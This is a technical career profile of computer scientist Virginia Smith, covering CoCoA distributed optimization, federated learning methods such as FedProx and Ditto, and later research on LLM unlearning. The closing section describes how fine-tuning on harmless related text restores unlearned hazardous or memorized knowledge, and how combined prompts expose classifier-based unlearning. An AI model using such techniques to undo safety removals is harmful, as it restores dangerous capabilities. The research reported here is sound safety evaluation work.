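# Virginia Smith: a career from distributed optimization at Berkeley to machine learning at Carnegie Mellon

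## Doctoral work at Berkeley and the CoCoA method, to 2017

Virginia Smith is an American computer scientist and the Leonardo Associate Professor of Machine Learning at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *Virginia Smith*, a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review, Smith earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and held a postdoctoral position at Stanford University before joining Carnegie Mellon. Smith's doctoral research was on distributed optimization, which trains one model on data split across several machines that must exchange results. Smith later worked on federated learning, where the data stay on the phones or in the institutions that hold them, and then on the safety of large language models.

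### Education and the AMPLab

Smith earned undergraduate degrees in mathematics and computer science at the University of Virginia, according to *Virginia Smith*, a profile on the site of the machine learning podcast TWIML AI. Michael I. Jordan, who works on statistics and machine learning, and David Culler, who works on computer systems, jointly advised Smith at Berkeley. Smith's thesis, *System-Aware Optimization for Machine Learning at Scale* (2017), draws on both fields. It argued that the classical measures of an optimization method, whether it finds the right model and after how many iterations, leave out how long each iteration takes on a real computing system. A method that needs few iterations can still be slow if each one has to wait for communication over the network.

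Smith did this work as a member of the AMPLab (Algorithms, Machines and People), a Berkeley laboratory where machine learning and computer systems researchers worked together on analyzing large data sets. Its best-known product was Apache Spark, open-source software for running a computation over a cluster of machines. Earlier cluster software typically wrote intermediate results to disk after each pass through the data, whereas Spark can keep the data in memory. That suits training, which reads the same data repeatedly. Once each machine could read its own share quickly, exchanging results over the network became the main delay. Others in the laboratory also worked on training across clusters. *KeystoneML*, by Sparks, Venkataraman and colleagues, describes a system that optimizes large machine learning applications from end to end. Smith's dissertation thanks Sparks and Venkataraman for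 their help with Spark.

As a student, Smith won a US National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship, an NDSEG Fellowship (a Department of Defense award for graduate study), the Google Anita Borg Memorial Scholarship, Berkeley's Tong Leong Lim Pre-Doctoral Prize and the MLconf Industry Impact Award. The notice for Smith's talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Systems-Aware Optimization for Machine Learning at Scale*, lists all five. A similar biography from MLconf, an industry conference, lists only the first four, presumably because it predates the conference's award. Smith also co-founded the Women in Technology Leadership Round Table in these years.

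### What a message costs

In Smith's doctoral work, a model is a list of weights w, and a data point x is a list of measurements, or features. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products to get a prediction, written wᵀx. The loss is a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the data, and training is the search for weights that lower it. A common method is to adjust the weights slightly to fit one data point, then do the same for the next, many thousands of times.

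This takes little time on one machine. When the points are spread over several machines, an adjustment on one depends on weights that the others are changing at the same time, so the machines have to send messages to share their changes. Jaggi, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Communication-Efficient Distributed Dual Coordinate Ascent*, put the delay in reading from a computer's own memory at about 100 nanoseconds and the delay in sending data over a standard network at about 250,000 nanoseconds. A machine could therefore make about 2,500 reads in the time it takes to send one message. The priority is to reduce the number of communication rounds, in which the machines send updates to a coordinator and receive the combined model.

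The simplest way to limit communication is to communicate only once: each machine fully trains a model on its own data, and a coordinator averages the results. But the average of the separate optima is not, in general, the optimum for all the data. Mini-batch methods, the usual compromise, process a batch of points between messages but compute every adjustment in the batch from the same old weights. As the batch grows, the weights become more outdated and each point contributes less.

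### How CoCoA works

The 2014 paper, to which Martin Jaggi and Smith contributed equally, offered a different compromise. CoCoA is short for Communication-efficient distributed dual Coordinate Ascent, and it applies to problems of the form

P(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(wᵀxᵢ),

where n is the number of data points and ℓᵢ is the loss on point i. The first term, the regularizer, penalizes large weights with strength λ, which discourages the model from fitting accidents of the data. Training means making P as small as possible. Linear regression, logistic regression and the support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can) all fit this mould.

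Every weight in w bears on every data point, so the problem does not divide neatly among machines that hold different points. The remedy is to work on the dual problem, a second optimization problem with one variable αᵢ per data point, whose solution also gives the solution of the original. Here the aim is to make

D(α) = −(λ/2)‖Aα‖² − (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ*(−αᵢ)

as large as possible. The columns of the matrix A are the points xᵢ divided by λn. The function ℓᵢ* is the conjugate of the loss: its value at u is the largest value that ua − ℓᵢ(a) reaches as a varies. Any choice of α yields weights through the rule w = Aα. The sum in D separates into one term per point, so that only the term with Aα ties the machines together, and Aα is just w. A machine therefore needs to know nothing about the data or dual variables elsewhere beyond the single vector w.

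With K machines, each holding its own points and their dual variables, a communication round runs as follows.

1. Every machine starts from the same shared w.
2. A local solver on machine k raises D by changing only that machine's dual variables, with all the others fixed. Any solver will do. Jaggi and colleagues used stochastic dual coordinate ascent, which picks a local point at random, finds the change in its αᵢ that raises D most, applies the change at once to αᵢ and to a local copy of w, and repeats this H times.
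3. The machine sends the resulting change in the weights, Δwₖ. This is one vector, the same length whether H is one or a million.
4. The coordinator adds the average of the K changes to w and sends the new w back. Each machine scales down the changes to its dual variables by the same factor 1/K, so that w = Aα still holds.

Users can also use the dual to decide when to stop training. D(α) can never exceed the minimum of P, so for the current weights w, the duality gap P(w) − D(α) is an upper limit on how far P(w) is above that minimum, even though the minimum is unknown. Training can end once the gap falls below a chosen tolerance. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights directly, has no comparable test.

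The number of local steps H sets the trade between computation and communication. At H = 1 the method sends a message for every data point it processes. At a very large H each machine solves its local problem exactly, but exactly for a picture of the other machines that is out of date. For smooth losses, Jaggi and colleagues proved that each round multiplies the expected shortfall in D by at most

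1 − (1 − Θ) · (1/K) · λnμ/(σ + λnμ).

Here Θ is the fraction of the gap to the local optimum that remains after the local solver runs, μ is larger for smoother losses, and σ can be zero when points on different machines share no features. More local steps can reduce Θ only as far as zero, so the guaranteed progress per round has an upper limit, and the factor 1/K lowers that limit with each machine added.

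### Averaging, adding and CoCoA+

That 1/K comes from the averaging in step 4. A small example shows why it is there and what its drawback is. Two machines each hold one data point with x = 1 and y = 1. The loss is ½(w − y)², λ is 1, and training starts at w = 0. The full problem is to minimize ½w² + ½(w − 1)², so the optimum is w = 1/2.

For this loss ℓ*(−α) = −α + α²/2, and w = (α₁ + α₂)/2. The first machine, with α₂ fixed at zero, maximizes

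−½(α₁/2)² + ½(α₁ − α₁²/2) = α₁/2 − (3/8)α₁².

The maximum is at α₁ = 2/3, which changes w by 1/3. The second machine has an identical point, so it computes the same change. Averaging the two changes gives w = 1/3, which is too small, while adding them gives w = 2/3, which is too large by the same amount because neither local problem accounts for the other machine's change. In both cases P is 5/18 and D is 2/9, so the duality gap is 1/18, which is larger than the true error of 1/36.

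Further rounds of averaging move w closer to the optimum, to 1/3, then 4/9, then 13/27. With two machines, repeated adding also converges, alternately overshooting and undershooting the optimum. With more machines, it may not converge. If four machines each hold the same point and λ is lowered to 1/4, the optimum becomes 4/5, but plain adding moves w to 2, then −1, then 3.5, farther from the optimum each time.

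Ma, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Adding vs. Averaging in Distributed Primal-Dual Optimization*, escaped the dilemma by changing the local problem instead of the final step. In their variant, CoCoA+, each machine multiplies the quadratic penalty on its own change by a factor σ′, which makes large moves more expensive. They proved that σ′ = K is always safe for adding. In the two-machine example the first machine now maximizes

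−2 · ½(α₁/2)² + ½(α₁ − α₁²/2) = α₁/2 − α₁²/2,

so α₁ = 1/2 and w moves by 1/4. The two changes add up to exactly 1/2, and the duality gap is zero after a single round. (The four-machine case lands on 4/5 just as directly.)

The factor K is exactly right in this example because identical points overlap completely, which is the worst case. Real data overlap less, so K is larger than necessary, though this appears to slow training only slightly. When Ma and colleagues spread RCV1, a collection of news texts, over eight machines, the best σ′ was about 4 and training diverged at 2 or below, while the safe value of 8 was only slightly slower than the best.

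For smooth losses and evenly divided data, if the local solutions are equally accurate, the number of rounds that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to (λμK + 1)/(λμ) with averaging and to (λμ + 1)/(λμ) with adding, which doesn't depend on the number of machines, K. The advantage of adding depends on the regularization, and the two bounds are nearly equal when λμK is far below 1. Consistent with this, CoCoA+ had a larger lead over CoCoA for larger λ in the experiments, which used a different loss.

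Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2016), who were outside the group, judged in *A General Distributed Dual Coordinate Optimization Framework for Regularized Loss Minimization* that the original CoCoA performed worse in practice than a variant of DisDCA, a method Tianbao Yang had published in 2013, and that CoCoA+ fixed this. Yang's variant already added its updates but had no proof of convergence. Ma and colleagues themselves showed that CoCoA+ reduces to this variant when the local solver is coordinate ascent, the data are evenly divided and σ′ equals K. CoCoA+ therefore mainly contributed a proof that an existing update rule converges, along with the freedom to use other solvers. Zheng and colleagues, who had a competing method to present, also objected that the number of rounds grows in proportion to the condition number, which rises as the regularization weakens. When regularization is weak,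 a cluster may be no faster than one machine.

### The general framework and the experiments

Both early versions required a regularizer with some curvature everywhere, such as ‖w‖². Many users prefer the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, because it sets most weights to exactly zero, so the model depends on few features. The L1 penalty's graph consists of straight lines, so the earlier theory did not apply. The standard fix is to add a little curvature to the penalty, but in one test a small addition slowed training and a larger one changed the solution.

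Smith, Forte and colleagues (2018) avoided the repair in *CoCoA*, which they had submitted in October 2016. Their general framework can run the same scheme on either the original problem or the dual. When it runs on the original problem, the machines usually divide the data by feature instead of by point, and each message carries one number per data point instead of one per feature. This makes the messages smaller for a data set like webspam, which has 350,000 points and 16 million features.

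The three papers tested the method on Spark clusters that the researchers rented from Amazon.

| Paper | Data sets (machines) | Rivals | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaggi and colleagues | covertype (4), RCV1 (8), ImageNet (32) | mini-batch SGD, mini-batch dual coordinate ascent, local SGD | 25 times on average |
| Ma and colleagues | covertype (4), RCV1 (8); further runs on epsilon with up to 100 | original CoCoA, mini-batch SGD | 2 times over CoCoA on epsilon, nearly 7 on RCV1 |
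| Smith and colleagues | url (4), kddb (4), epsilon (8), webspam (16) | mini-batch methods, gradient descent, quasi-Newton methods, ADMM | up to 50 times |

The 2014 data sets ranged from 522,911 points with 54 features to 32,751 points with 160,000 features. Every run trained a support vector machine, and the researchers timed how long each method took to get within 0.001 of the best value. Jaggi and colleagues report the factor of 25 as a speedup over mini-batch methods in the abstract, but as a speedup over the best competitor in the body of the paper. The competitors should include local SGD, which also updates its weights between messages, yet they describe the lead over local SGD only as "significant", so the figure probably fits the mini-batch comparison better.

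The tests of the general framework were broader. On regression with the L1 penalty, the strongest rival was OWL-QN, which uses curvature estimates to choose its steps. It took 50 times as long as CoCoA on the webspam dataset. On support vector machines, ADMM came second. Like CoCoA, it gives each machine its own subproblem, but users must tune its penalty setting. Smith and colleagues tuned the rivals carefully and took several from Spark's library, so the comparison looks fair, although they also picked the best H for CoCoA from several options. They found that a higher H always reduced the number of rounds but did not always save time, and advised spending about as long on local work as a round of communication takes.

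Smith's talks used the largest of these numbers. The abstracts of the MIT talk and of *A General Framework for Communication-Efficient Distributed Optimization* (2016), a talk Smith gave at MLconf in San Francisco, both cite speed-ups of "up to 50x" over leading distributed methods, and the dissertation repeats the figure. It matches the webspam result against OWL-QN, so it is the top of a range measured on clusters of four to sixteen machines with one processor core each, and a user should not expect it on an ordinary problem.

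### Where the guarantees stop

The 2014 proof covered only smooth losses, but the experiments in the same paper used the hinge loss of the support vector machine, which has a corner. Ma and colleagues extended the proof to losses like this a year later. All three versions require convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Such a function has no local minimum higher than its global minimum, where a search could get stuck. Convexity also allows the dual to reach the same value as the original problem. Without it, the duality gap may never reach zero, however good the weights are.

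Deep networks fail this condition because they multiply weights from different layers. The simplest example is a network that predicts uvx from two weights u and v, trained on the point x = 1, y = 1. The weights u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 both fit perfectly, but halfway between them, at u = v = 0, the prediction is 0 and the loss is ½, so the loss is not convex. The prediction is also no longer a plain weighted sum of the features, which CoCoA requires to give each data point its own dual variable.

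Innovators Under 35's *Virginia Smith* (2021), an award profile, describes Smith's PhD as beginning with the question of how to train a neural network on data held by multiple machines. By 2017, Smith and her collaborators had answered that question only for convex models with linear predictions. An engineer can still let each machine take many local steps on a neural network and then average the weights, but without the dual problem, CoCoA's stopping test and convergence proof do not apply.

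## Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and federated learning, 2017 to 2021

The exact dates of Smith's postdoctoral position at Stanford are unclear. *Federated Multi-Task Learning* (Smith, Chiang and colleagues, 2017) lists Stanford as Smith's affiliation, so Smith was probably there by the end of that year. Biographies from MIT Technology Review and TWIML AI mention the position but give no dates, host or research topic.

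Smith's start at Carnegie Mellon is also poorly documented. NeurIPS's speaker page, *Prof. Virginia Smith* (2018), lists an invited talk at a workshop on machine learning for phones and other consumer devices. The title "Prof." suggests that Smith had a faculty post by the end of 2018, though the page names no university. Smith's papers list Carnegie Mellon as an affiliation by 2020 at the latest. According to TWIML AI, Smith was an assistant professor in the Machine Learning Department, with a courtesy appointment in Electrical and Computer Engineering.

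### From the data centre to the phone

In these years Smith worked mainly on federated learning, in which devices keep their data and send only model updates. A company could use it, for example, to predict heart attacks from wearable sensors without collecting the readings.

CoCoA, the method from Smith's doctorate, ran on a few similar machines in a data centre. A federated network may have millions of devices with different processors, batteries and connections. A coordinator that waits for every device has to wait for the slowest, and some never respond because they have run out of power or lost their connection. In a data centre, engineers can shuffle the data so that every machine holds a similar sample, but each phone has only its own user's data, and some users produce far more than others. Researchers call these differences, in both devices and data, heterogeneity.

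The standard starting point is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017. In each communication round, the coordinator sends the current model to a small random group of devices. Each device trains it for a few epochs (passes through its own data), and the coordinator averages the resulting models.

FedAvg works on neural networks, but when devices hold different data, the averaged model can miss the minimum of their combined loss. Suppose one device has the loss ½w² and another has (3/2)(w − 1)². Their sum is smallest at w = 3/4. If each device minimizes its own loss, the devices return 0 and 1, which average to 1/2, and further rounds give the same answer. Less local training reduces the error but requires more communication.

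### MOCHA: a related model for each device

Smith, Chiang and colleagues gave up the single shared model. Their method, MOCHA, gives each device t its own weights wₜ and minimizes

Σₜ Σᵢ ℓₜ(wₜᵀxₜⁱ, yₜⁱ) + R(W, Ω).

The first term sums each device's loss on its own data. The matrix W holds the weights of all the devices, and Ω describes how the devices are related. The regularizer R pulls the weights of related devices together, so that a device with little data can learn from similar ones. This is an early form of personalization, in which each device or user has its own model but still learns from the others.

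Nobody knows in advance which devices are related, so MOCHA alternates between learning the relationships, Ω, and the devices' models, W. With W fixed, the coordinator updates Ω, which requires no access to the data. With Ω fixed, the devices update W using an extension of CoCoA. The original CoCoA theory assumed that every machine solves its local problem to the same accuracy in every round. MOCHA lets this accuracy vary by device and by round, from an exact solution to no progress at all, as when a device drops out. A slow phone can therefore send whatever it has finished by the deadline.

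Smith and colleagues compared the resulting models with a single shared model and with models that each device trained alone. All the models were support vector machines. The figures are average error rates, in percent, over ten random splits of the data.

| Data (devices) | One shared model | Separate models | Related models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone motion sensors (30) | 2.23 | 1.34 | 0.46 |
| Google Glass motion sensors (38) | 5.34 | 4.92 | 2.02 |
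| Roadside vehicle sensors (23) | 13.4 | 7.81 | 6.59 |

The shared model did worst on all three data sets, even though it learned from the most data. In simulations of 3G, LTE and WiFi networks, MOCHA also trained faster than CoCoA, which had to wait for the devices with the hardest local problems.

These networks were tiny, and two surveys doubted that the approach would scale. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), most multi-task methods assume that every device takes part in every round and stores its own model between rounds. *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) calls full participation "clearly impractical" and lists it as a limitation of MOCHA. This slightly overstates the problem, since Smith and colleagues proved convergence for smooth losses as long as every device has some chance of taking part in each round. But their bound on the number of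 rounds is proportional to 1/(1 − p), where p is the highest probability that a device drops out. If devices take part in only one round in a hundred, the bound is a hundred times larger than if they always take part. In the simulations, MOCHA handled frequent dropouts well but converged to the wrong solution when one device never took part.

MOCHA also inherited CoCoA's restriction to convex losses, so it could not train deep networks. The Innovators Under 35 profile describes Smith's personalization technique as merging the most similar local models into a few. That doesn't quite fit MOCHA, which keeps one model per device and uses the similarities only to set how strongly the models are pulled toward each other.

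### FedProx: a limit on drift

For neural networks, Smith's group returned to a single shared model and modified FedAvg. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced FedProx. Tian Li, the lead author, was then at Carnegie Mellon, and Smith was the last author. In round t, each chosen device k receives the shared weights w_t and approximately minimizes

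F_k(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_t‖²,

where F_k is the loss on its own data. The penalty makes it costly to move far from the shared model. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, which FedAvg in practice discards. With μ = 0 and the same amount of work on every device, FedProx is simply FedAvg.

In the two-device example above, μ = 3 moves the final answer from 1/2 to 2/3, and μ = 9 moves it to 5/7, closer to the true optimum of 3/4. A larger μ also slows convergence. FedAvg reaches its final answer in one round, whereas each round of FedProx closes only 3/8 of the remaining distance to its own final answer at μ = 3 and less than a fifth at μ = 9.

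The general theory has the same trade-off. Li and colleagues measured the differences between devices with a number B, which equals 1 when all devices have the same loss and grows as their gradients, the directions in which the loss rises fastest, differ more. They proved that FedProx converges to an approximate stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, if B is small enough and μ is set suitably. Greater precision requires a larger μ. The proof covers non-convex losses and rounds in which the coordinator chooses only K devices, but B must be below √K, or about 3.2 for the ten devices per round in the experiments. Li and colleagues did not prove that FedProx is faster than ordinary distributed SGD, and they acknowledge that methods with local training can be slower when the data differ between devices.

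They tested FedProx on one synthetic and four real data sets, which they divided among simulated devices. In the handwritten digit data set, for example, each of 1,000 devices held images of only two of the ten digits. The devices chosen for each round were supposed to train for 20 epochs, but in the hardest setting 90% of them had time for only a random, smaller number. In that setting, FedProx's test accuracy was on average 22 percentage points higher than FedAvg's.

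The penalty was responsible for only part of this large gain. FedAvg discarded the work of nine devices out of ten, and keeping that work without the penalty (μ = 0) already made training faster and more stable. Li and colleagues also chose the learning rate (the size of each training step) by running FedAvg with one local epoch, then used the same rate for 20 epochs, which may have put FedAvg at a disadvantage. The evidence for the penalty itself comes from the runs without slow devices, where it stabilized training on unlike data and made some diverging runs converge. It could slow training when all devices had similar data.

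Users have to choose μ. Too small a value has no effect, too large a value slows training, and the best value ranged from 0.001 to 1 across the five data sets. Li and colleagues proposed a simple rule that raises μ by 0.1 whenever the loss rises and lowers it by 0.1 after the loss falls for five consecutive rounds. The rule worked well on two synthetic data sets, even when μ started at a deliberately bad value. They still listed automatic tuning as future work, because their theory gives no direct way to calculate μ.

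### LEAF: data with real users

Simulations like these depend on how researchers divide the data. Many early studies cut a standard image collection into artificial pieces, while companies kept more realistic data to themselves. *LEAF* (Caldas, Duddu and colleagues, 2018), a project that included Smith and researchers at Google, offered an open-source alternative. It has one synthetic data set and five that follow natural divisions: handwriting by writer, celebrity photographs by celebrity, Twitter and Reddit posts by account, and Shakespeare's plays by speaking role. These five range from 1,129 speaking roles to about 1.66 million Reddit users.

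LEAF also includes code for FedAvg, MOCHA and mini-batch SGD, and measures of computation, communication and accuracy. It reports accuracy for the devices at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles because an average can hide failures on some devices. On the Twitter data, Caldas and colleagues found that including users with only a few posts barely changed the median accuracy but sharply lowered accuracy at the 25th percentile.

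The 2021 survey *Towards Personalized Federated Learning* describes LEAF as one of the earliest and most popular benchmarks in the field. It adds that LEAF does not fully reflect real heterogeneity because it reuses existing public data sets. However, public data sets from real federated settings were often small, so LEAF was a reasonable compromise.

### q-FFL: more weight on the worst-served devices

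In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) aimed to make accuracy more even across devices, which they called fairness. Fairness more commonly means that a model treats groups such as men and women alike, but they compared individual devices and used no personal attributes. In a July 2021 interview, *Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning with Virginia Smith*, TWIML AI asked Smith how this meaning of fairness differs from the one in AI ethics.

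FedAvg minimizes a weighted sum of the devices' losses, Σ p_k F_k(w), which can be low even if a few devices do very badly. The new objective, q-FFL, raises each loss to a power:

Σₖ p_k F_k(w)^(q+1) / (q + 1).

The gradient of this objective multiplies device k's weight by F_k(w)^q. A device with twice the loss of another therefore gets twice the weight at q = 1 and 32 times the weight at q = 5. At q = 0 the objective is the ordinary one, and as q grows it approaches one that considers only the device with the highest loss. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues adapted the idea from wireless networks, where operators use a similar formula to share capacity among users.

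The variance of accuracy across devices fell by 45% on average over four data sets, with little change in average accuracy. Much of this came from the roadside vehicle sensors, where the variance fell by 84% and accuracy on the worst tenth of devices rose from 43.0% to 69.9%. On the other three data sets, the variance fell by between 27% and 35%. Users again have to choose a parameter, q, and its best value depends heavily on the data. It was 5 for the vehicle sensors and 0.001 for Shakespeare. Li and colleagues suggested training several models with different values of q and letting each device pick the one that does best on its own held-out data.

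### Ditto: why fairness and robustness conflict

Methods like q-FFL give more weight to devices with high loss, which is risky if some devices are malicious or faulty. A device with false labels usually has a high loss because its data contradict everyone else's, so it gains influence. Defences against such devices typically discard or shrink unusual updates, which can also suppress updates from honest users with unusual data. Training a single shared model requires choosing how much each device counts, and honest devices with unusual data are hard to distinguish from malicious or faulty ones.

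Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, argued that heterogeneity is a root cause of this conflict and that personalization can ease it. Their method trains a shared model w* in the usual way and also gives each device k a personal model v_k, which minimizes

F_k(v_k) + (λ/2)‖v_k − w*‖².

At λ = 0 each device learns alone, and as λ grows the personal models approach the shared one. FedProx uses a similar penalty to produce a better shared model, whereas Ditto keeps a different model on each device. An unusual user no longer depends entirely on the shared model, and an attacker who corrupts the shared model does less harm to everyone else.

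The best λ depends on how far a device can trust its own data. Li, Hu and colleagues calculated it for a simple problem in which each of K devices estimates one number from n noisy measurements:

λ* = (σ²/n) · K / (Kτ² + (Kₐ/(K − 1))(τₐ² − τ²)).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, τ² is the variance of the true values across honest devices, Kₐ is the number of malicious devices, and τₐ² is the larger variance of their values. Suppose there are ten devices, with σ²/n = 1 and τ² = 1. If all are honest, λ* is 1, and each device gives equal weight to its own average and the shared one. If three are malicious with τₐ² = 31, λ* falls to 1/2, and each honest device gives its own average two thirds of the weight.

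In this problem, the same λ* gives Ditto both its highest accuracy and its most even accuracy, so the two goals no longer conflict. Li and colleagues extended the result to a class of linear regressions. The result does not cover neural networks or more sophisticated attacks, and the formula requires quantities that nobody would know in practice, such as the number of attackers.

The experiments used three attacks: false labels, random updates, and model replacement, in which malicious devices scale up their updates so that they dominate the average. The researchers measured accuracy only on honest devices. The table gives some of the average accuracies, in percent, on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and FEMNIST, the handwriting data from LEAF. TERM is a successor to q-FFL, also from Li, Smith and collaborators.

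| Data and attack (share of malicious devices) | Shared model | Separate models | TERM | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, none | 91.1 | 87.6 | 90.9 | 94.3 |
| Fashion MNIST, false labels (50%) | 85.5 | 87.6 | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Fashion MNIST, model replacement (50%) | 27.5 | 87.6 | 13.1 | 87.3 |
| FEMNIST, none | 80.4 | 62.8 | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| FEMNIST, false labels (50%) | 72.7 | 62.7 | 56.2 | 76.2 |
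| FEMNIST, model replacement (20%) | 31.4 | 62.0 | 29.9 | 61.3 |

The TERM column supports the claim of a conflict. Without an attack, TERM did about as well as the shared model, but it lost far more accuracy when labels were false. Ditto did better than both in all six rows, although under the strongest model replacement attacks it did no better than devices that trained alone. Over all data sets and attacks, Ditto was about 6 percentage points more accurate than the strongest existing defence. On clean data, it was 5 points more accurate than TERM, with about 10% less variance across devices.

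Li, Hu and colleagues gave Ditto some help in these tests. They assumed that each device could detect whether an attack was strong, and offered the device smaller values of λ if it was. A real phone may not be able to detect this. They also helped several of the rival defences by giving them the number of malicious devices to expect.

Ditto's lead over other personalization methods was much smaller. With false labels on half the devices, it reached 76.7% on FEMNIST, against 75.6% for the next best method. On the celebrity photographs it reached 72.1%, the same as plain fine-tuning, in which each device trains the finished shared model further on its own data, while Per-FedAvg reached 75.6%. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from personalization in general rather than from Ditto's particular penalty, which fits the paper's broader argument. All these figures come from simulations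 with the small models typical of the time.

Even with personalization, the model updates sent in federated learning can reveal something about a user's data, though the data never leave the phone. The usual remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one user's contribution but tends to lower accuracy. Li, Hu and colleagues pointed out that Ditto sends the same messages as ordinary federated learning, so developers can add the same noise for the same degree of privacy and may recover some accuracy through the personal models. They left a full study of this to future work.

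By 2023, Ditto had a better reputation for scalability than MOCHA. *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* describes it as a scalable framework. Ditto works with neural networks and needs only a few devices in each round, but like MOCHA, it requires each device to store its personal model between rounds. Li, Hu and colleagues avoided this requirement in another version, where devices fine-tune their personal models after the shared model is finished. That version was less accurate in their test when 20% of devices carried out model replacement, probably because the attackers had already corrupted the shared model before fine-tuning began.

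## Work on the safety of large language models, 2022 to 2026

Smith began publishing on the safety of large language models in 2024. That year, Smith and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon posted two critical papers on unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training data from a model. Smith's earlier work on federated learning also concerned users' data, but unlearning deals with data that a developer has already used. In a 2025 paper on unlearning, Smith and colleagues divided the data by user and reused several data sets from federated learning.

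### Why developers want models to forget

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. Some of this text is private, copyrighted or dangerous, and people may ask a company to delete their data. The surest way to remove the influence of unwanted data is exact unlearning, which produces a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without it. But retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, and whoever holds the model may not have the original training data.

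Most research therefore concerns approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never learned from the data to be removed, called the forget set. A common method is gradient ascent, which lowers the probability that the model assigns to each next word in the forget set, whereas ordinary training raises it. Researchers then test whether the model fails questions about the forget set and still does well on a retain set.

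### Benign relearning

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues, with Smith as last author, tested whether a model that fails questions about material it was meant to forget has lost the knowledge or only stopped producing it. They fine-tuned unlearned models on small amounts of harmless text related to that material. The text did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the models could not simply learn them again from it.

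In one test, the forget set described ten invented authors, and the fine-tuning text left out one book by each. The models recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning. In another test, a model had memorized an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearned it. After fine-tuning on general facts about the characters, it again reproduced passages word for word.

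The third test used WMDP, a benchmark that uses proxy questions to measure hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security. GPT-4 graded answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. One model averaged 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after fine-tuning on harmless related text, close to its level before unlearning. The grades measure how well an answer addresses the question, so some of the recovered answers may have been wrong.

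Hu and colleagues explained the effect with a toy experiment. They trained a model to memorize long strings of common names, some of which contained the pair "Anthony Mark". They made the model unlearn these strings until it never produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on the same strings cut off at "Anthony". This text did not contain the name "Mark", but the model became more likely to write it after "Anthony". The table shows how often the pair came back, depending on how many times it had appeared in a string.

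| Fine-tuning steps | Appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them, so when fine-tuning made "Anthony" likely again, it also brought back "Mark". The zero recovery rates for a pair that appeared only once suggest that knowledge weakly linked to the fine-tuning text is much harder to recover.

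Hu and colleagues acknowledged that their models were small, with at most about eight billion parameters, and that the choice of model affects both unlearning and relearning. Their results were also weaker against RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set instead of lowering the probability of its words. Models that had gone through RMU recovered answers to multiple-choice questions but not the ability to complete sentences. Hu and colleagues did not test filters on questions and answers, which a company could also use to defend a model. Filters offer less protection when a developer releases the model's weights, because users can run the model without the filters.

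### Topic or sentence structure

Hu and colleagues found that relearning worked better when the new text was more closely related to the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), at Yonsei University, disputed this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They re-examined BLUR, a later benchmark by Hu and others that had ranked fine-tuning texts by topic. BLUR trained on each text for a fixed number of passes, so longer texts produced more updates to the model. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of updates and recorded its best result, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the characters.

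They then compared topic and sentence structure directly. The target questions asked for the full names of invented authors whom the model had unlearned. One fine-tuning set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same wording, but about different authors. Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences as

1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one).

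By this measure, "cat" and "cart" have a similarity of 0.75. The same-wording set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, and the same-author set 0.23. The same-wording set consistently recovered more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it recovered names within a few updates, while the same-author set recovered none.

Edit count is a crude measure of sentence structure, and the questions about invented authors follow unusually rigid patterns, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary prose. But the toy experiment with names also fits this explanation. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while Japanese text ending in the same name restored it only 9% of the time, no more often than gibberish did.

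Yoon and colleagues found that fine-tuning on an unrelated topic can also bring back unlearned knowledge, which makes the problem broader. They did not dispute that the knowledge survives unlearning. Their results also suggest a partial remedy, since models forgot faster and relearned less when they paraphrased the forget set into varied sentences before unlearning.

### Weak benchmarks

In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues, with Smith as last author, argued that standard tests miss knowledge that survives unlearning because the tests are flawed. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate questions for the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be retained. A method can pass such a test by learning to tell the two kinds of question apart, without removing anything from the model.

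To expose this, Thaker and colleagues asked about two invented authors in a single prompt, one from the forget set and one from the retain set. A model retrained without the forget set got the first author wrong and the second right, as it should. A model unlearned by preference optimization, which trains it to prefer refusals, refused to answer either question. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, missed the forbidden one and answered both correctly. Over the whole test, though, preference optimization and ECO both tended to refuse the entire prompt, so they did much worse on the retain questions than when those were asked alone. Gradient ascent, which benign relearning had easily reversed, was stable here, although its answers to retain questions were worse to begin with.

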